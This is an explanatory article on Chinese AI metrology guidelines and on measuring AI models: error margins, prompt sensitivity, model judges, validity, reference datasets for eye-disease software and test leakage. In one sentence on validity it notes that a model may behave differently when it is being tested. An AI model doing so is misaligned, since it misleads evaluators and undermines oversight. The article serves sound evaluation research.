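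GB/Z 177-2026 sets out how manufacturers and testers grade the intelligence of consumer devices. SAMR approved it on 30 April 2026, a week before the public launch, in *关于批准发布《人工智能终端智能化分级 第1部分：参考框架》等16项国家标准化指导性技术文件的公告* (2026). The notice's title classifies it as a "guiding technical document" (指导性技术文件), which ranks below even a recommended national standard.

The series has two general parts and seven for particular products, from phones to earphones, according to SESEC's *AI Terminal Intelligence Grading Standards Published for Consumer Products*. Grades run from L1 to L4, but L4 will remain undefined until the technology matures. All products share these labels, but the tests and thresholds depend on the type of device, so an L2 speaker and an L2 laptop aren't necessarily equally intelligent. In metrology terms, their grades have different measurands, meaning they measure different quantities.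 This is reasonable for a shopping label, but quite far from the unified "weights and measures" that SAMR wants for AI.

### How could the guidelines gain force?

The device grades show how a voluntary document can start to matter commercially. MIIT plans to publish a catalogue of AI devices that includes the grades, which SESEC expects to lead to "informal but influential market gatekeeping". Zhang and Gong want to go further and link the grades to the subsidies that Chinese consumers get for trading in old goods. A manufacturer could then still lawfully ignore the grades, but its products might cost shoppers more than a rival's. Officials could use AI metrology results in the same ways.

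Public buyers could also ask for them. A city hospital could limit bids to companies whose diagnostic software has a result traceable to a national reference dataset, once such a dataset exists. The public procurement market is worth more than 3 trillion yuan, according to a Yicai headline, and NPC Observer's *NPCSC Session Watch* (2026) shows that the government procurement law was on the legislature's agenda in June 2026. However, in its April notice on testing laboratories, SAMR listed the tests for which a laboratory can hold an official qualification and told buyers not to demand the qualification for anything else. The hospital could still require the measurement, but it shouldn't insist that an officially qualified laboratory carry it out unless the list covers that kind of AI test.

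Product approval would probably be the quickest way to create a real obligation, at least in medicine. A company can't sell diagnostic software in China until it has been registered by the drug and device regulator, which is under SAMR. If the regulator's reviewers began to expect results on a certified dataset, developers would have to supply them, whatever the legal rank of the guidelines. SAMR has already chosen healthcare as a pilot field. Providers of public-facing generative AI also have to register with the Cyberspace Administration, but SAMR doesn't control that process.

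Mandatory standards would apply to more companies. In 2026 the national standardisation administration ordered work on 29 of them, including one on basic safety requirements for AI agents (《智能体应用安全基本要求》). If the drafters set a numerical limit, such as a maximum rate of unauthorised actions, inspectors will need a way to measure it that gives consistent results in different laboratories. Metrology would then become part of a legal duty even if the standard didn't mention the guidelines. A general AI law could have a similar effect. NDRC called for faster progress on one in July, according to the Merits & Tree digest.

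The Metrology Law may be the slowest route to making AI measurement compulsory, though it seems the most obvious one. It dates from 1985 and mainly covers measuring instruments. Inspectors can fine a shop for using an unverified scale, for example, because scales used in trade are subject to compulsory verification. The law's implementing rules define measuring instruments as devices, meters, gauges and reference materials, and datasets and language models don't easily fit that definition. Provinces can already base technical specifications for reference data and the traceability of algorithms on the law, as Fujian's market regulator does in its call for projects, but these specifications don't require developers to have their systems measured.

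A revision could widen the law's reach. SAMR's October draft, *中华人民共和国计量法（2021年10月征求意见稿）* (2021), defines metrology as all activities to make measurement uniform, without mentioning instruments. An institute that certified a reference dataset for AI would clearly fall under that definition. Developers probably still wouldn't have to use the institute's services unless regulators also made some AI tests compulsory.

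The revision of the Metrology Law has progressed slowly. In its priorities for 2024, *2024年全国计量工作要点*, SAMR hoped to get the draft through the State Council and on to the legislature. Two years later, SAMR still listed "advancing the revision" as a task. The Metrology Law was not among the ten bills before the legislature's August 2026 session.

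## How would the performance of an AI model be measured?

A metrologist would measure a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, in the same steps used for the greengrocer's apples: define the quantity to be measured, choose a procedure, list the sources of error, combine them, and report a value with its uncertainty. Ordinary statistics can already give a sound margin of error for a score. Deciding what the score represents is harder, and it isn't clear that any reference standard exists to trace it to.

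### Defining the measurand

"How good is this model?" is too vague to measure, so a tester has to choose a specific quantity, such as the share of secondary-school physics questions that the model answers correctly. The tester also has to fix the version of the model, the instructions that go with each question, how long the model may reason before answering, whether it may use a calculator, and which answers count as correct. If one laboratory allows a calculator and another doesn't, they are measuring different quantities.

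The tester also has to decide whether to measure performance on the test questions alone or on similar questions too. NIST's *New Report* (2026), which summarises statistical guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes two measurands that testers often confuse. *Benchmark accuracy* is a model's performance on the particular questions in the test. *Generalized accuracy* is its performance on the much larger set of similar questions from which the test could have been drawn. A school choosing a model cares about generalized accuracy, because its pupils won't ask the questions in the test. NIST points out that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

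China already has a written standard for testing large AI models. The Standardization Administration of China's *Artificial intelligence—Large-scale model* (2025), numbered GB/T 45288.2-2025, covers 46 tasks, from classifying text to generating video with sound. For each ability, the tester needs at least 200 test items, runs the test three times and reports the average. The standard doesn't require the tester to report the uncertainty of the result, and the National Institute of Metrology isn't among the dozens of organisations that drafted it.

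### 850 correct answers out of 1,000

Suppose a model answers 850 of 1,000 questions correctly, a score of 85.0%. If the measurand is benchmark accuracy and the model gives the same answers every time, this is simply a count, and chance doesn't come into it. If the measurand is generalized accuracy, the 1,000 questions are a sample, and another 1,000 would have produced a slightly different score. For a proportion *p* and *n* questions, the typical size of that difference is the *standard error*:

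√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.85 × 0.15/1,000) ≈ 0.011, or 1.1 percentage points

Roughly twice the standard error gives a 95% margin, so the result is 85.0% ± 2.2 points.

A rival model scores 870 on the same test, and its standard error is also about 1.1 points. If the tester treats the two scores as independent, the standard error of the gap is √(1.1² + 1.1²), or about 1.6 points, and the 95% margin is about 3 points. The 2-point gap is smaller than that margin, so on this calculation the test does not show which model is better.

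But the two models answered the same questions, and the tester can use that. Suppose their answers compare like this:

| | Rival right | Rival wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First model right | 830 | 20 |
| First model wrong | 40 | 110 |

On 940 questions the models did equally well or badly, so those questions don't help show which one is better. On the other 60, the rival won 40 and lost 20. The standard error of the gap is now about √60/1,000, or 0.8 points, and the margin is about 1.5. The rival leads by 2 ± 1.5 points, so the gap is real. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be a coin toss, and 60 tosses would split 40 to 20, or more unevenly, only slightly more than 1% of the time.

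Pairing works because a hard batch of questions lowers both scores, and subtracting one score from the other cancels this shared effect. Mass laboratories use the same method when they compare two weights in quick succession on one balance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends pairing for AI tests whenever practical.

Miller also corrects for questions that come in groups. If a test has five questions about each of 200 passages, a model that misreads a passage may get all five wrong, so the 1,000 questions contain less information than 1,000 unrelated ones. If answers about the same passage had a correlation of 0.3, the standard error of the first model's score would rise from 1.1 to about 1.7 points.

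Models can also answer the same question differently between runs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates this variation from the variation caused by the choice of test questions. In one example, two models each solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval, and one must lead by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Comparing the models question by question, known as pairing, reduces the required lead to 8 points, and also averaging many answers to each question reduces it to 2 to 4 points. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models across many tests and found that, after pairing, the variation in their answers usually mattered more than the choice of questions.

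The three runs in the Chinese standard therefore help, but they can't make up for a small sample of questions. With the minimum of 200 items, a score of 85% has a standard error of 2.5 points and a margin of error of 5 points, even if the model gives the same answers in every run. A buyer who saw only published scores of 85% for one model and 90% for another couldn't be confident that the second was better.

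Few researchers do these calculations. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models and found that 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *Metrology for AI* (Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2019) had already argued that a benchmark is an instrument, and that researchers should state its precision and the smallest difference it can detect, as they would for a balance.

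### Prompt wording

The 1.1 points account only for the choice of questions. The tester also chose one wording of the *prompt*, the text that the model receives, and another wording might have given a different score.

Suppose a change of wording typically moves the score by 2 points. Metrologists call this typical size a *standard uncertainty*, and they combine it with the standard error as they would the greengrocer's uncertainties: √(1.1² + 2²) ≈ 2.3 points. The 95% margin roughly doubles, from 2.2 to about 4.5 points, so the tester should report 85.0% ± 4.5 points.

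Adding more questions would barely reduce the total uncertainty. With 10,000 questions, the standard error from sampling would fall to 0.4 points, but the total would still be 2.0 because every question would share the same style of prompt. Asking the original 1,000 questions in four different wordings would reduce the uncertainty from wording from 2 points to 1 and the total to about 1.5, and would require only 4,000 answers instead of 10,000.

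The prompt's wording also affects how certain the rival's lead is. If a new prompt raises or lowers both scores equally, the effect cancels and the margin on the gap remains 1.5 points. If it moves each score by 2 points independently, the margin grows to nearly 6 points, and a 2-point lead is again inconclusive. The paired test shows that the rival is better with one wording, but only a test with several wordings can show whether it still leads when the wording changes.

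Researchers disagree about how much wording affects scores. Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) report the largest effect in *The Wording Effect*. They took 500 problems from each of three benchmarks, had a language model reword every problem about 20 times, used a second model to remove rewordings that changed the answer, and gave the rest to eight fairly small open models. They then calculated a best-case score, which counts a problem as solved if the model gets any version right, and a worst-case score, which requires it to get every version right. The two scores differed by 74.7 points on average. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, scored 93.4% on the original wording of a set of school maths problems, but 38.2% in the worst case and 99.2% in the best.

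These figures describe the worst case across rewordings, not a margin of error. If each rewording made a random 4.5% of Phi-4's right answers wrong, only about 40% of those answers would stay right across all 20 rewordings, which is close to what happened. Yet its score on any one rewording would fall by only about 4 points. The worst-case score also falls as a researcher tries more rewordings, whereas a standard uncertainty should stabilize.

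Thakur and colleagues also had no people check the rewordings. Given one of them, Phi-4 replied that it had too little information to add up the thickness of four books. The printed version of that rewording is abridged, and it is a string of questions that gives no thicknesses. If the full version gave none either, the reply was correct. Replacing the models that wrote, checked and marked the rewordings reduced the share of problems that went from right to wrong from 46% to as little as 34%. The effect is still large, but some of it may come from how it was measured.

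Changes to prompts affect larger models too. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) changed the prompts of popular benchmarks without changing the task, and found that a single change altered the ranking of models in 63% of cases. On six multiple-choice tests, typos and similar damage to words lowered the scores of Claude Opus 4.5, then one of the strongest models, by an average of about 6.5% at worst, while paraphrasing lowered them by only 0.4%. For GPT-5, which they ran with minimal reasoning, the figures were 9.3% and 5.7%.

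Whether the typos belong in the calculation depends on the measurand. A tester who wants to know how a model handles clean exam questions can leave them out, but one who wants to know how it will handle questions from customers typing on their phones should include them.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, blame much of the problem on rigid scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. When they used a conventional scoring method based on the probabilities the model gave to the answer options, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on a set of school science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged whether the answer was right, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points, and it was between about 0.5 and 2 points for all seven models. Human markers also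 found the answers fairly stable, although on 27% of questions at least one template changed whether the answer was right.

Rigid scoring can't explain the whole difference, because Thakur and colleagues also used a model as the judge and accepted "twelve" for "12". A likelier explanation is that Hua and colleagues varied the instructions and format around a question, while Thakur and colleagues rewrote the question itself. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), which also paraphrased the questions, reports that models chose at least two different answers in 15–30% of cases.

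The 2 points in the example are therefore at the upper end of the range for a change of template with good scoring, but could be too low for rewritten questions or messy input. A laboratory would have to measure the effect for each test. A metrological technical specification could set how many wordings to use and who should approve them.

### Graders and other sources of error

Multiple-choice tests have an answer key, but essays, summaries and replies to dangerous requests need a judge. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), written by government institutes from several countries, describes automatic grading, often by a language model, as increasingly central to how organisations compare AI systems. The judge is then part of the measuring instrument, so its errors affect the result.

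In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three language models judge whether 141 responses by four chatbots to prompts from a safety benchmark were safe. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance (the squared uncertainty) of the average score. Disagreements between judges over particular responses added another 16.7%, while the wording of the judges' instructions contributed less than 0.5%. In this experiment and one on political content, conventional standard errors were 53–70% too small.

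He got a very different breakdown for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The test has no judge, and differences between questions were the largest source of variance. Prompt wording explained only 2.7% of the variance, and accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. A laboratory therefore can't reuse one test's list of errors for another.

Messing proposes a small pilot that varies all the factors at once to show where more effort would help. For the safety test, using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would roughly halve the standard error, at nine times the cost. Running every combination with eight repeats would cost 120 times as much as the original test and reduce the error by only another 5%.

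Metrologists set out such a list as an *uncertainty budget*. For the model with 850 correct answers, it might look like this:

| Source of error | Standard uncertainty (points) | How to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Sample of questions, with one run | 1.1 | More questions, and repeated runs |
| Prompt wording | 2.0 | Average over several wordings |
| Grading | Close to 0 with a correct answer key | Check the key; for written answers, use several judges and compare them with people |
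| Combined | 2.3 | Start with the wording |

A budget includes only the errors the tester has thought of, so it also helps to check the whole set-up. The inspector checks that a scale shows zero when empty and the right value with a known weight on it. AI testers have equivalent checks. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adapts a method that first compares two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero, and then compares conditions that researchers know have an effect. If the set-up finds a difference between the two samples from the same model, the tester knows that something is wrong before comparing that model with a rival.

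### Does the score measure what its name says?

A small uncertainty doesn't make a score meaningful, because a test called "reasoning" may precisely measure something else. Psychologists have worried for decades about *construct validity*, the degree to which a score supports claims about the ability it is named after. Weighing goods doesn't raise this problem, because physicists agree on what mass is.

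Bean and colleagues' review was mainly about validity, meaning whether a test measures what it claims to measure. Twenty-nine experts read the 445 papers, which appeared between 2018 and 2024. Most papers (78.2%) defined what their test was meant to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence of validity, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. These figures are approximate because reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately. Later benchmarks may be better.

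A test can fail to measure what it is meant to, even if no one has made an obvious mistake. Bean and colleagues mention AIME, an American mathematics competition whose questions AI developers often use. Competitors may not use calculators, so the examiners choose numbers that are easy to work with. A model could do well on AIME and still get the same problems wrong with longer numbers, which an engineer would meet every day. Another problem is that about a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a particular structure, such as a data file with fixed headings. A model that solves the problem but gets the structure wrong loses the mark, so the score partly measures how well it follows formatting rules.

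People also use the same name for different things. The Chinese standard asks human markers to rate a model's answers from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, one of which is harmfulness (有害性). Its definition includes violence, discrimination and content at odds with China's "core socialist values". A French or American laboratory that measured "harmfulness" would leave out the last of these. Even if that laboratory and a Chinese one both worked carefully and reported small uncertainties, their scores would not be comparable, because they would be measuring different quantities.

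Tests designed for people are a particular problem. *Position* (2025), which argues that AI tests need an explicit theory of capability, says that testers inherit assumptions about behaviour that hold for humans but not for models. Examiners rarely repeat a question in different words, because a student who understands one version will usually understand the others. The studies of prompt wording show that this isn't safe to assume of a model. Human ratings of difficulty don't carry over well to models either. When NIST analysed 22 models on a set of graduate-level science questions, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models.

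A score can also be misleading if the test questions leaked into the training data or if the model behaves differently when it is being tested.

Showing that a test is valid requires evidence from outside it. Scores should correlate much more with scores on other tests of the same ability than with scores on unrelated tests. Most importantly, they should predict what happens in use. For the tumour program described earlier, a hospital could check whether the version with the higher score on certified scans also misses fewer tumours among its own patients. Reasoning has no such simple check, because people want it for so many purposes. If two sensible tests of reasoning rank two models in opposite orders, adding questions to either test won't show which model reasons better. Metrologists call this *definitional uncertainty*, the doubt that remains because the measurand is loosely defined,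 and they usually deal with it by defining something narrower to measure.

### Can a score be traceable if there is no unit?

The UK's National Physical Laboratory explains that national metrology institutes trace results to the International System of Units (SI). The SI has no unit of intelligence, so on a strict view, "traceable" in the guidelines' slogan can mean only that someone has kept good records of the test.

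Supporters of AI metrology accept part of this. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls for closer ties with established metrology, but concedes that researchers don't always know the right units or categories in advance. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that current ways of measuring AI risk generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision. Metrologists have at least taken up the subject. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), near Paris, held a workshop in March 2026 with a session on "metrology for AI systems", according to its agenda, *AI in a metrological context* (2026). The session's three talks covered conformity assessment, certification, and metrics and data, but none of their titles mentioned a unit.

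The best reply to the strict view is that chemists and doctors have long relied on many quantities that are defined by a procedure. The octane number of petrol, for example, measures how well it resists knocking, which happens when fuel ignites too early in the cylinder. Chemists assigned the value 100 to one pure liquid, iso-octane, and 0 to another, heptane. A laboratory burns the petrol in a standard engine under fixed conditions and finds the blend of the two liquids that knocks equally. If that blend is 95% iso-octane, the petrol is rated 95. Nobody can weigh or time resistance to knocking directly, but laboratories around the world can check their results against the same two liquids.

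Medicine has a similar arrangement for people who take the blood thinner warfarin. Their doctors need to know how slowly their blood clots, but the clotting time depends on the chemical a laboratory adds to start clotting. Each manufacturer compares its chemical, directly or through other references, with a preparation held for the World Health Organization, and obtains an exponent that corrects for the chemical's sensitivity. Suppose two laboratories use different chemicals. Healthy blood clots in 12 seconds at both, while a patient's blood takes 24 seconds at one and 17 at the other. The ratios of the patient's clotting time to the healthy one are 2.0 and 1.4. If the exponents are 1 and 2, the corrected ratios are 2.0¹ and 1.4², both about 2, so a doctor can use either laboratory.

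An AI test could work the same way. A metrology institute could certify a set of questions, fix the procedure, and publish the score of one model whose files never change. That model would take the place of the reference liquid. A laboratory that ran the test on it and got a different score would know that its set-up was wrong. Results would then be traceable in the technical sense, even though the reference wasn't a physical unit.

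Even with such a chain, an octane number depends on the test procedure. Petrol marked 95 in Germany would be marked about 91 in the United States, because Americans average the result with that of a second, harsher engine test. Drivers can use either number to judge whether their engine will knock. An "intelligence score" would need similar proof that it predicts something people care about.

A refiner who blends petrol to do better in the octane test ends up with fuel that knocks less, but a developer who trains a model to do better in a test may get a higher score and little else. Test questions also lose their value once most models answer nearly all of them, while iso-octane will be just as useful in fifty years.

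Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, want to go further and build a common scale for different abilities. They point out that many familiar units began as agreements. The metre was originally one ten-millionth of the distance from the North Pole to the equator, and James Watt's horsepower made it possible to compare a mill with other machines. Their own reference is the human population. The difficulty of a question is

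*L* = −log<sub>B</sub>(*p*)

where *p* is the share of the world's people who would answer it correctly and *B* is the base of the scale. If *B* is 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and one that only one in a hundred can answer is at level 2. A model's level in, say, logical reasoning would then have the same meaning whichever test it took.

The weakest part of this scale is *p*, because nobody has put these questions to a representative sample of humanity. Romero and colleagues start with results from school surveys and other human tests, and ask a language model to estimate how everyone else would have done. They checked the method by predicting a whole sample's results from those of a subgroup, and report low errors for the best version. But this check covers only populations that had taken the tests. The kilogram is traced to a constant of nature, while this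 scale is traced to a language model's estimates for people who were never tested, so for now it is closer to a proposed unit than an established one.

"Reliability" is easier to measure than "intelligence", because much of it comes down to counting. The share of runs in which a system completes a task, for example, needs no physical unit. But the word covers several quantities. NIST describes two tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. One involved word problems about simple tables, and the other asked whether logical arguments were valid. The models were more consistent on the tables when a question was repeated, but their success also varied more from one question to the next than it did on the logical arguments. Which results a buyer would call reliable therefore depends on whether they want the same answer every time or equal performance on every question.

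Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends findings from its researchers' work on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps. The researchers split reliability into twelve measures and applied them to 14 models. A laboratory could define each measure and attach an uncertainty to it. An overall reliability score would also depend on how much weight each measure received. Those weights depend on what the user needs, so a laboratory cannot determine them by measurement.

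Procedure-defined traceability therefore seems achievable for narrow quantities, such as the share of lung tumours of a given size that a program finds in certified scans. The only parameter SAMR names, the reliability of diagnostic algorithms, could be broken down into such quantities. Wei and Zeng also hope to see understanding and reasoning measured, but this isn't yet possible, at least not under those names.

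## How can a dataset serve as a measurement standard?

An inspector checks a scale with a certified weight. A set of medical scans with known diagnoses can check diagnostic programs in the same way, but it needs a similar certificate stating what the scans represent, how often their labels are likely to be wrong and how long the set stays valid. It also has to stay out of developers' training data, a requirement that doesn't apply to physical weights. Scientists who work for China's drug regulator have already built something close to such a set for eye disease, although they call it a test set rather than a measurement standard.

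### The three kinds of dataset in the guidelines

The guidelines call for three kinds of dataset: datasets "with the highest metrological characteristics" (具有最高计量特性), standard reference datasets (标准参考数据集) and test datasets (测试数据集). SAMR's summary, as Dai reported it, lists them without defining them.

The list looks like the ranks used for measurement standards. Metrologists accept the value of a *primary standard* without comparing it with another standard of the same quantity, calibrate *secondary standards* against the primary standard, and use *working standards* for everyday checks. An older edition of the international vocabulary of metrology defined a primary standard as one with "the highest metrological qualities", which is almost the guidelines' wording.

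| Dataset in the guidelines | Likely rank | Equivalent for mass | What it might be for lung scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest metrological characteristics | Primary | National standard of mass | A few hundred scans, each with a diagnosis confirmed by biopsy |
| Standard reference dataset | Secondary | Provincial laboratory's reference weight | Several thousand scans labelled by a panel of specialists |
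| Test dataset | Working | Inspector's weight | Scans that a testing laboratory runs through a company's program |

This comparison is an interpretation, and there is some reason to doubt the middle row. In metrology, "standard reference data" traditionally means carefully checked values that scientists look up instead of measuring, such as the density of water at each temperature. In the guidelines, the term may cover tables of such values as well as labelled scans.

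An institute can't compare two datasets directly, as it would two weights, but it could ask the panel that labelled the larger set to label the biopsy-confirmed scans too, without seeing the biopsy results. If the panel got 4% of those wrong, a similar share of its other labels is probably wrong. Strictly speaking, this calibrates the labellers rather than the data.

Unlike a weight, a dataset can also be copied exactly and for free, so every laboratory could in principle use the best one. The reasons to rank datasets as higher and lower standards would be that the best labels are expensive and that every use of a dataset risks exposing its contents.

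Eye researchers already rank the reference labels they test programs against. According to *Evaluating commercial multimodal AI for diabetic eye screening*, the first pivotal trial of an autonomous diagnostic system required "level 1" labels, and results against "level 3" labels typically overstate performance against level 1 labels by 10–30%. A program's score is therefore hard to interpret unless the rank of the labels is known.

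### What certifying a dataset involves

*Development and Application of a Standardized Testset* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2023) describes most of the necessary steps. The test set is for programs that check photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. The researchers work at the National Institutes for Food and Drug Control in Beijing and at an eye hospital in Guangzhou.

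The first step is to define the population. Wang and colleagues chose colour photographs of diabetic patients in hospitals, taken with approved cameras. They sorted them into seven classes: no retinopathy, four grades of severity, other eye diseases, and photographs too poor to grade. The last two matter because clinics will also run the software on such photographs. *基于真实环境的人工智能辅助免散瞳眼底照相筛查糖尿病视网膜病变的临床应用研究* (Hao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that screening failed for 3.7% of recent patients at a Tianjin hospital, mostly because their pupils were too small. A dataset with only sharp photographs would leave out such failures.

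Wang and colleagues collected 6,327 photographs from 11 hospitals in 10 provinces, taken with more than 13 types of camera. None came from a community clinic. About 40% show retinopathy, slightly above the 25–38% that the researchers cite for Chinese diabetics, and another 41% show other eye diseases. Healthy eyes and ungradable pictures together make up less than a fifth. The mix is sensible for finding a program's weaknesses, but it doesn't represent ordinary patients, and an institute that certified the set would have to say so.

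To find labellers, the researchers gave 47 ophthalmologists an exam, which 15 passed. A group of three then labelled each photograph, with each member working independently. If all three agreed, their label stood, subject to a spot check of one photograph in ten. Three senior graders chose the label for the rest. The groups agreed on 3,694 photographs, split two to one on 2,356, and gave three different answers on 277.

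The senior graders often overruled the majority, siding with it on only about 1,000 of the photographs with a two-to-one split. If they were right, a simple vote would have mislabelled about 1,300 photographs, roughly a fifth of the set. Using the hospitals' original labels would have been even worse, since they matched the final ones only 62% of the time.

Agreement between labellers doesn't establish how often they are wrong, because doctors with similar training can make the same mistakes. The 15 who passed the entrance exam had a kappa of 0.75 on it, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Estimating the error rate of the labels requires further evidence, such as a second panel that labels a sample afresh or a more reliable medical test. Spot checks help, but they can't rule out a small error rate. Even if the senior graders had found no mistakes in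 the 369 unanimous labels they sampled, the error rate among all the unanimous labels could still be as high as 0.8%, at 95% confidence.

### A perfect program that scores 95%

Suppose an institute has 1,000 photographs, each labelled "ill" or "healthy", and estimates that 5% of the labels are wrong. A program that classifies every photograph correctly would score 95%, because the scoring software would mark it wrong on the 50 mislabelled photographs. To score 100%, a program would have to repeat all of the labellers' mistakes.

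Suppose a program of unknown quality also scores 95%, disagreeing with the labels on 50 photographs. At best, those photographs are the 50 mislabeled ones, and the program is perfect. At worst, the program is wrong on all 50 and also agrees with the 50 bad labels, so it makes 100 mistakes and its true accuracy is 90%. Two programs with the same score could therefore differ by 10 percentage points in true accuracy.

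The greengrocer could correct for her scale because the inspector had found that it read 4 g high. To correct this score, an institute would need to know how often the program and the labellers get the same photographs wrong. This probably happens fairly often, since blurred or borderline pictures are hard for both. If the institute doesn't know how often, it should include label error in the uncertainty budget, where 5 points would exceed the margin of about 2 points that comes from having only 1,000 questions.

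A single label error rate for the whole dataset isn't enough either. Wang and colleagues tested five programs from different developers. All five found only 64–75% of cases of moderate retinopathy, the mildest grade that calls for referral to a specialist. On severe cases and healthy eyes, they were right more than 95% of the time on average. The programs may be poor at detecting borderline disease, but the labels may also be less certain there. A label error rate for each class would help separate the two explanations.

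### Versions and expiry

Laboratories recalibrate weights at intervals because they wear and gather dirt. A dataset can instead become outdated as hospitals buy new cameras and doctors revise their grading rules. Wang and colleagues combined three stages of the Chinese guideline into one class to match the international grades, so a revision of either scheme could make their labels obsolete.

Institutes will also find and correct mistakes in their datasets. If an institute changes 20 labels out of 1,000, the score of an unchanged program can move by up to 2 points. Each release therefore needs a version number, a list of changes, and a digital fingerprint, which is a short code calculated from the files. If anyone alters the files, the code will no longer match. Laboratories should report the version along with the score.

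Japan's AI Safety Institute gives similar advice in *データ品質マネジメントガイドブック* (2026), a non-binding guidebook on data quality. It recommends version control, monitoring for "drift" (a change over time in the data a system receives), and planning from the start how to dispose of data. An expiry date on a reference dataset would force someone to check whether the old photographs still resemble new ones.

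### The same program with different patients

A certificate also has to specify the mix of ill and healthy people in the dataset, because one common measure of a diagnostic program depends heavily on it. Suppose a program has a sensitivity of 95% (the share of ill people it finds) and a specificity of 90% (the share of healthy people it clears). A laboratory tests it on a dataset in which half the people are ill. A city then uses it to screen residents, of whom 1% are ill.

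| | Test set | City screening |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Ill people | 500 | 100 |
| Ill people flagged | 475 | 95 |
| Healthy people flagged | 50 | 990 |
| Share of positive findings that are right | 475/525, or about 90% | 95/1,085, or about 9% |

The program is the same in both columns. In the city, healthy people outnumber ill ones by 99 to 1, so a 10% false alarm rate produces about ten false alarms for every real case. The share of patients who are ill in Tianjin falls between these extremes. Hao and colleagues found retinopathy in 21.4% of 14,305 people with type 2 diabetes, and at that rate about 72% of this program's positive results would be correct.

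Test makers have a good reason to include so many ill people. To find 500 of them at a rate of 1%, they would need to examine about 50,000 people. They can still use the half-ill set to measure sensitivity and specificity, and each hospital can then work out the reliability of a positive finding from its own rate of illness:

share right = *s* × *r* / (*s* × *r* + (1 − *c*) × (1 − *r*))

where *s* is the sensitivity, *c* the specificity and *r* the share of patients who are ill.

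Sensitivity can still vary with the mix of moderate and more advanced cases. Suppose a program finds 70% of moderate cases of retinopathy and 95% of more advanced ones, which is roughly what Wang and colleagues found. If half the cases are moderate, its overall sensitivity is 82.5%. If 80% are moderate, as they might be where doctors catch the disease early, it is 75%.

Label errors also do more damage when a disease is rare. If the city's doctors labeled every ill person correctly but marked 1% of the healthy people as ill, they would add 99 false cases to the 100 real ones. A perfect program would then seem to miss about half of all cases, even though 99% of the labels were right.

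All this makes published results hard to compare. The system in Tianjin had a sensitivity of 97.3% and a specificity of 95.9% for moderate or worse retinopathy. The five programs in Wang and colleagues' test had sensitivities of 80–86% and specificities of 73–89%. The Tianjin system may be better, but it was tested with different patients, cameras and labels. Testing it on the same photographs as the others would largely settle the question.

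### Can developers and testers share the same data?

SAMR plans to use the new datasets for both training and evaluation. Developers who train on well-labelled scans can build better programs, but any scans they train on are no longer valid as a test. The separate plan for industry datasets has the same two purposes, according to CSET.

An institute could release part of its data for training and keep the rest private for testing. It would have to divide the data by patient, and preferably by hospital, rather than by image. Otherwise, a patient's left eye might be in the training data and the right eye in the test data, and a program could score well by picking up features of that patient or camera unrelated to disease.

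Wang and colleagues collected the photographs for their test set independently of the developers, stored them on separate servers, and labelled them with software that couldn't export images. They consider public datasets better suited to training and competitions than to testing.

Results on public data can be inflated if a model was trained on the same images. In the study of commercial AI for eye screening, GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, found 88% of the cases of moderate or worse retinopathy in a public set called Messidor-2, with a specificity of 63%. The researchers treat these results as possible upper limits because OpenAI could have used the images in training, though they don't show that it did. Outsiders often can't check, since developers keep many details of their training data private. In *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, a field test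 in Liberia, researchers knew that the software's maker had used more than 200,000 retinal images, including well-known existing collections, but they couldn't get full details of the people in them.

The evidence for language models is more direct. In 2024, researchers at the company Scale AI wrote about 1,200 new problems to match a popular public test of school mathematics. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, and models more likely to reproduce the old questions word for word tended to drop further. The strongest models of the time dropped very little. Leakage can therefore inflate a score considerably, but a high score on a public test doesn't prove that leakage occurred.

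A test can also become too easy. Phi-4, for example, scored 93.4% on the original school maths problems, which leaves little room for a better model to score higher. Wrong answers in the key reduce that room further. If 3% of the key is wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score only 97%, and the difference between scores of 96% and 97% may come from errors in the key.

Scores above that ceiling are suspicious. If 5% of the labels are wrong and a model scores 99%, it must have reproduced at least four-fifths of the mistakes. It may have been trained on the answers, or it may have learned the labellers' habits from other data.

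The eye programs show a similar pattern. They do well on photographs of healthy eyes and severe disease, so those photographs barely help to rank them. Moderate cases are more useful, but doctors are also most likely to disagree about them. An institute that makes its test harder will probably have to spend more on labels to keep the same uncertainty.

### Secret, refreshed and generated tests

The most obvious remedy for leakage is to keep the test secret, and a medical AI evaluation centre in Beijing does something like this. The centre's *医疗人工智能应用评测体系简介* explains that a developer supplies an interface to its model, and the centre runs the model on datasets built by its own experts. The centre has started with chest surgery, including lung tumours.

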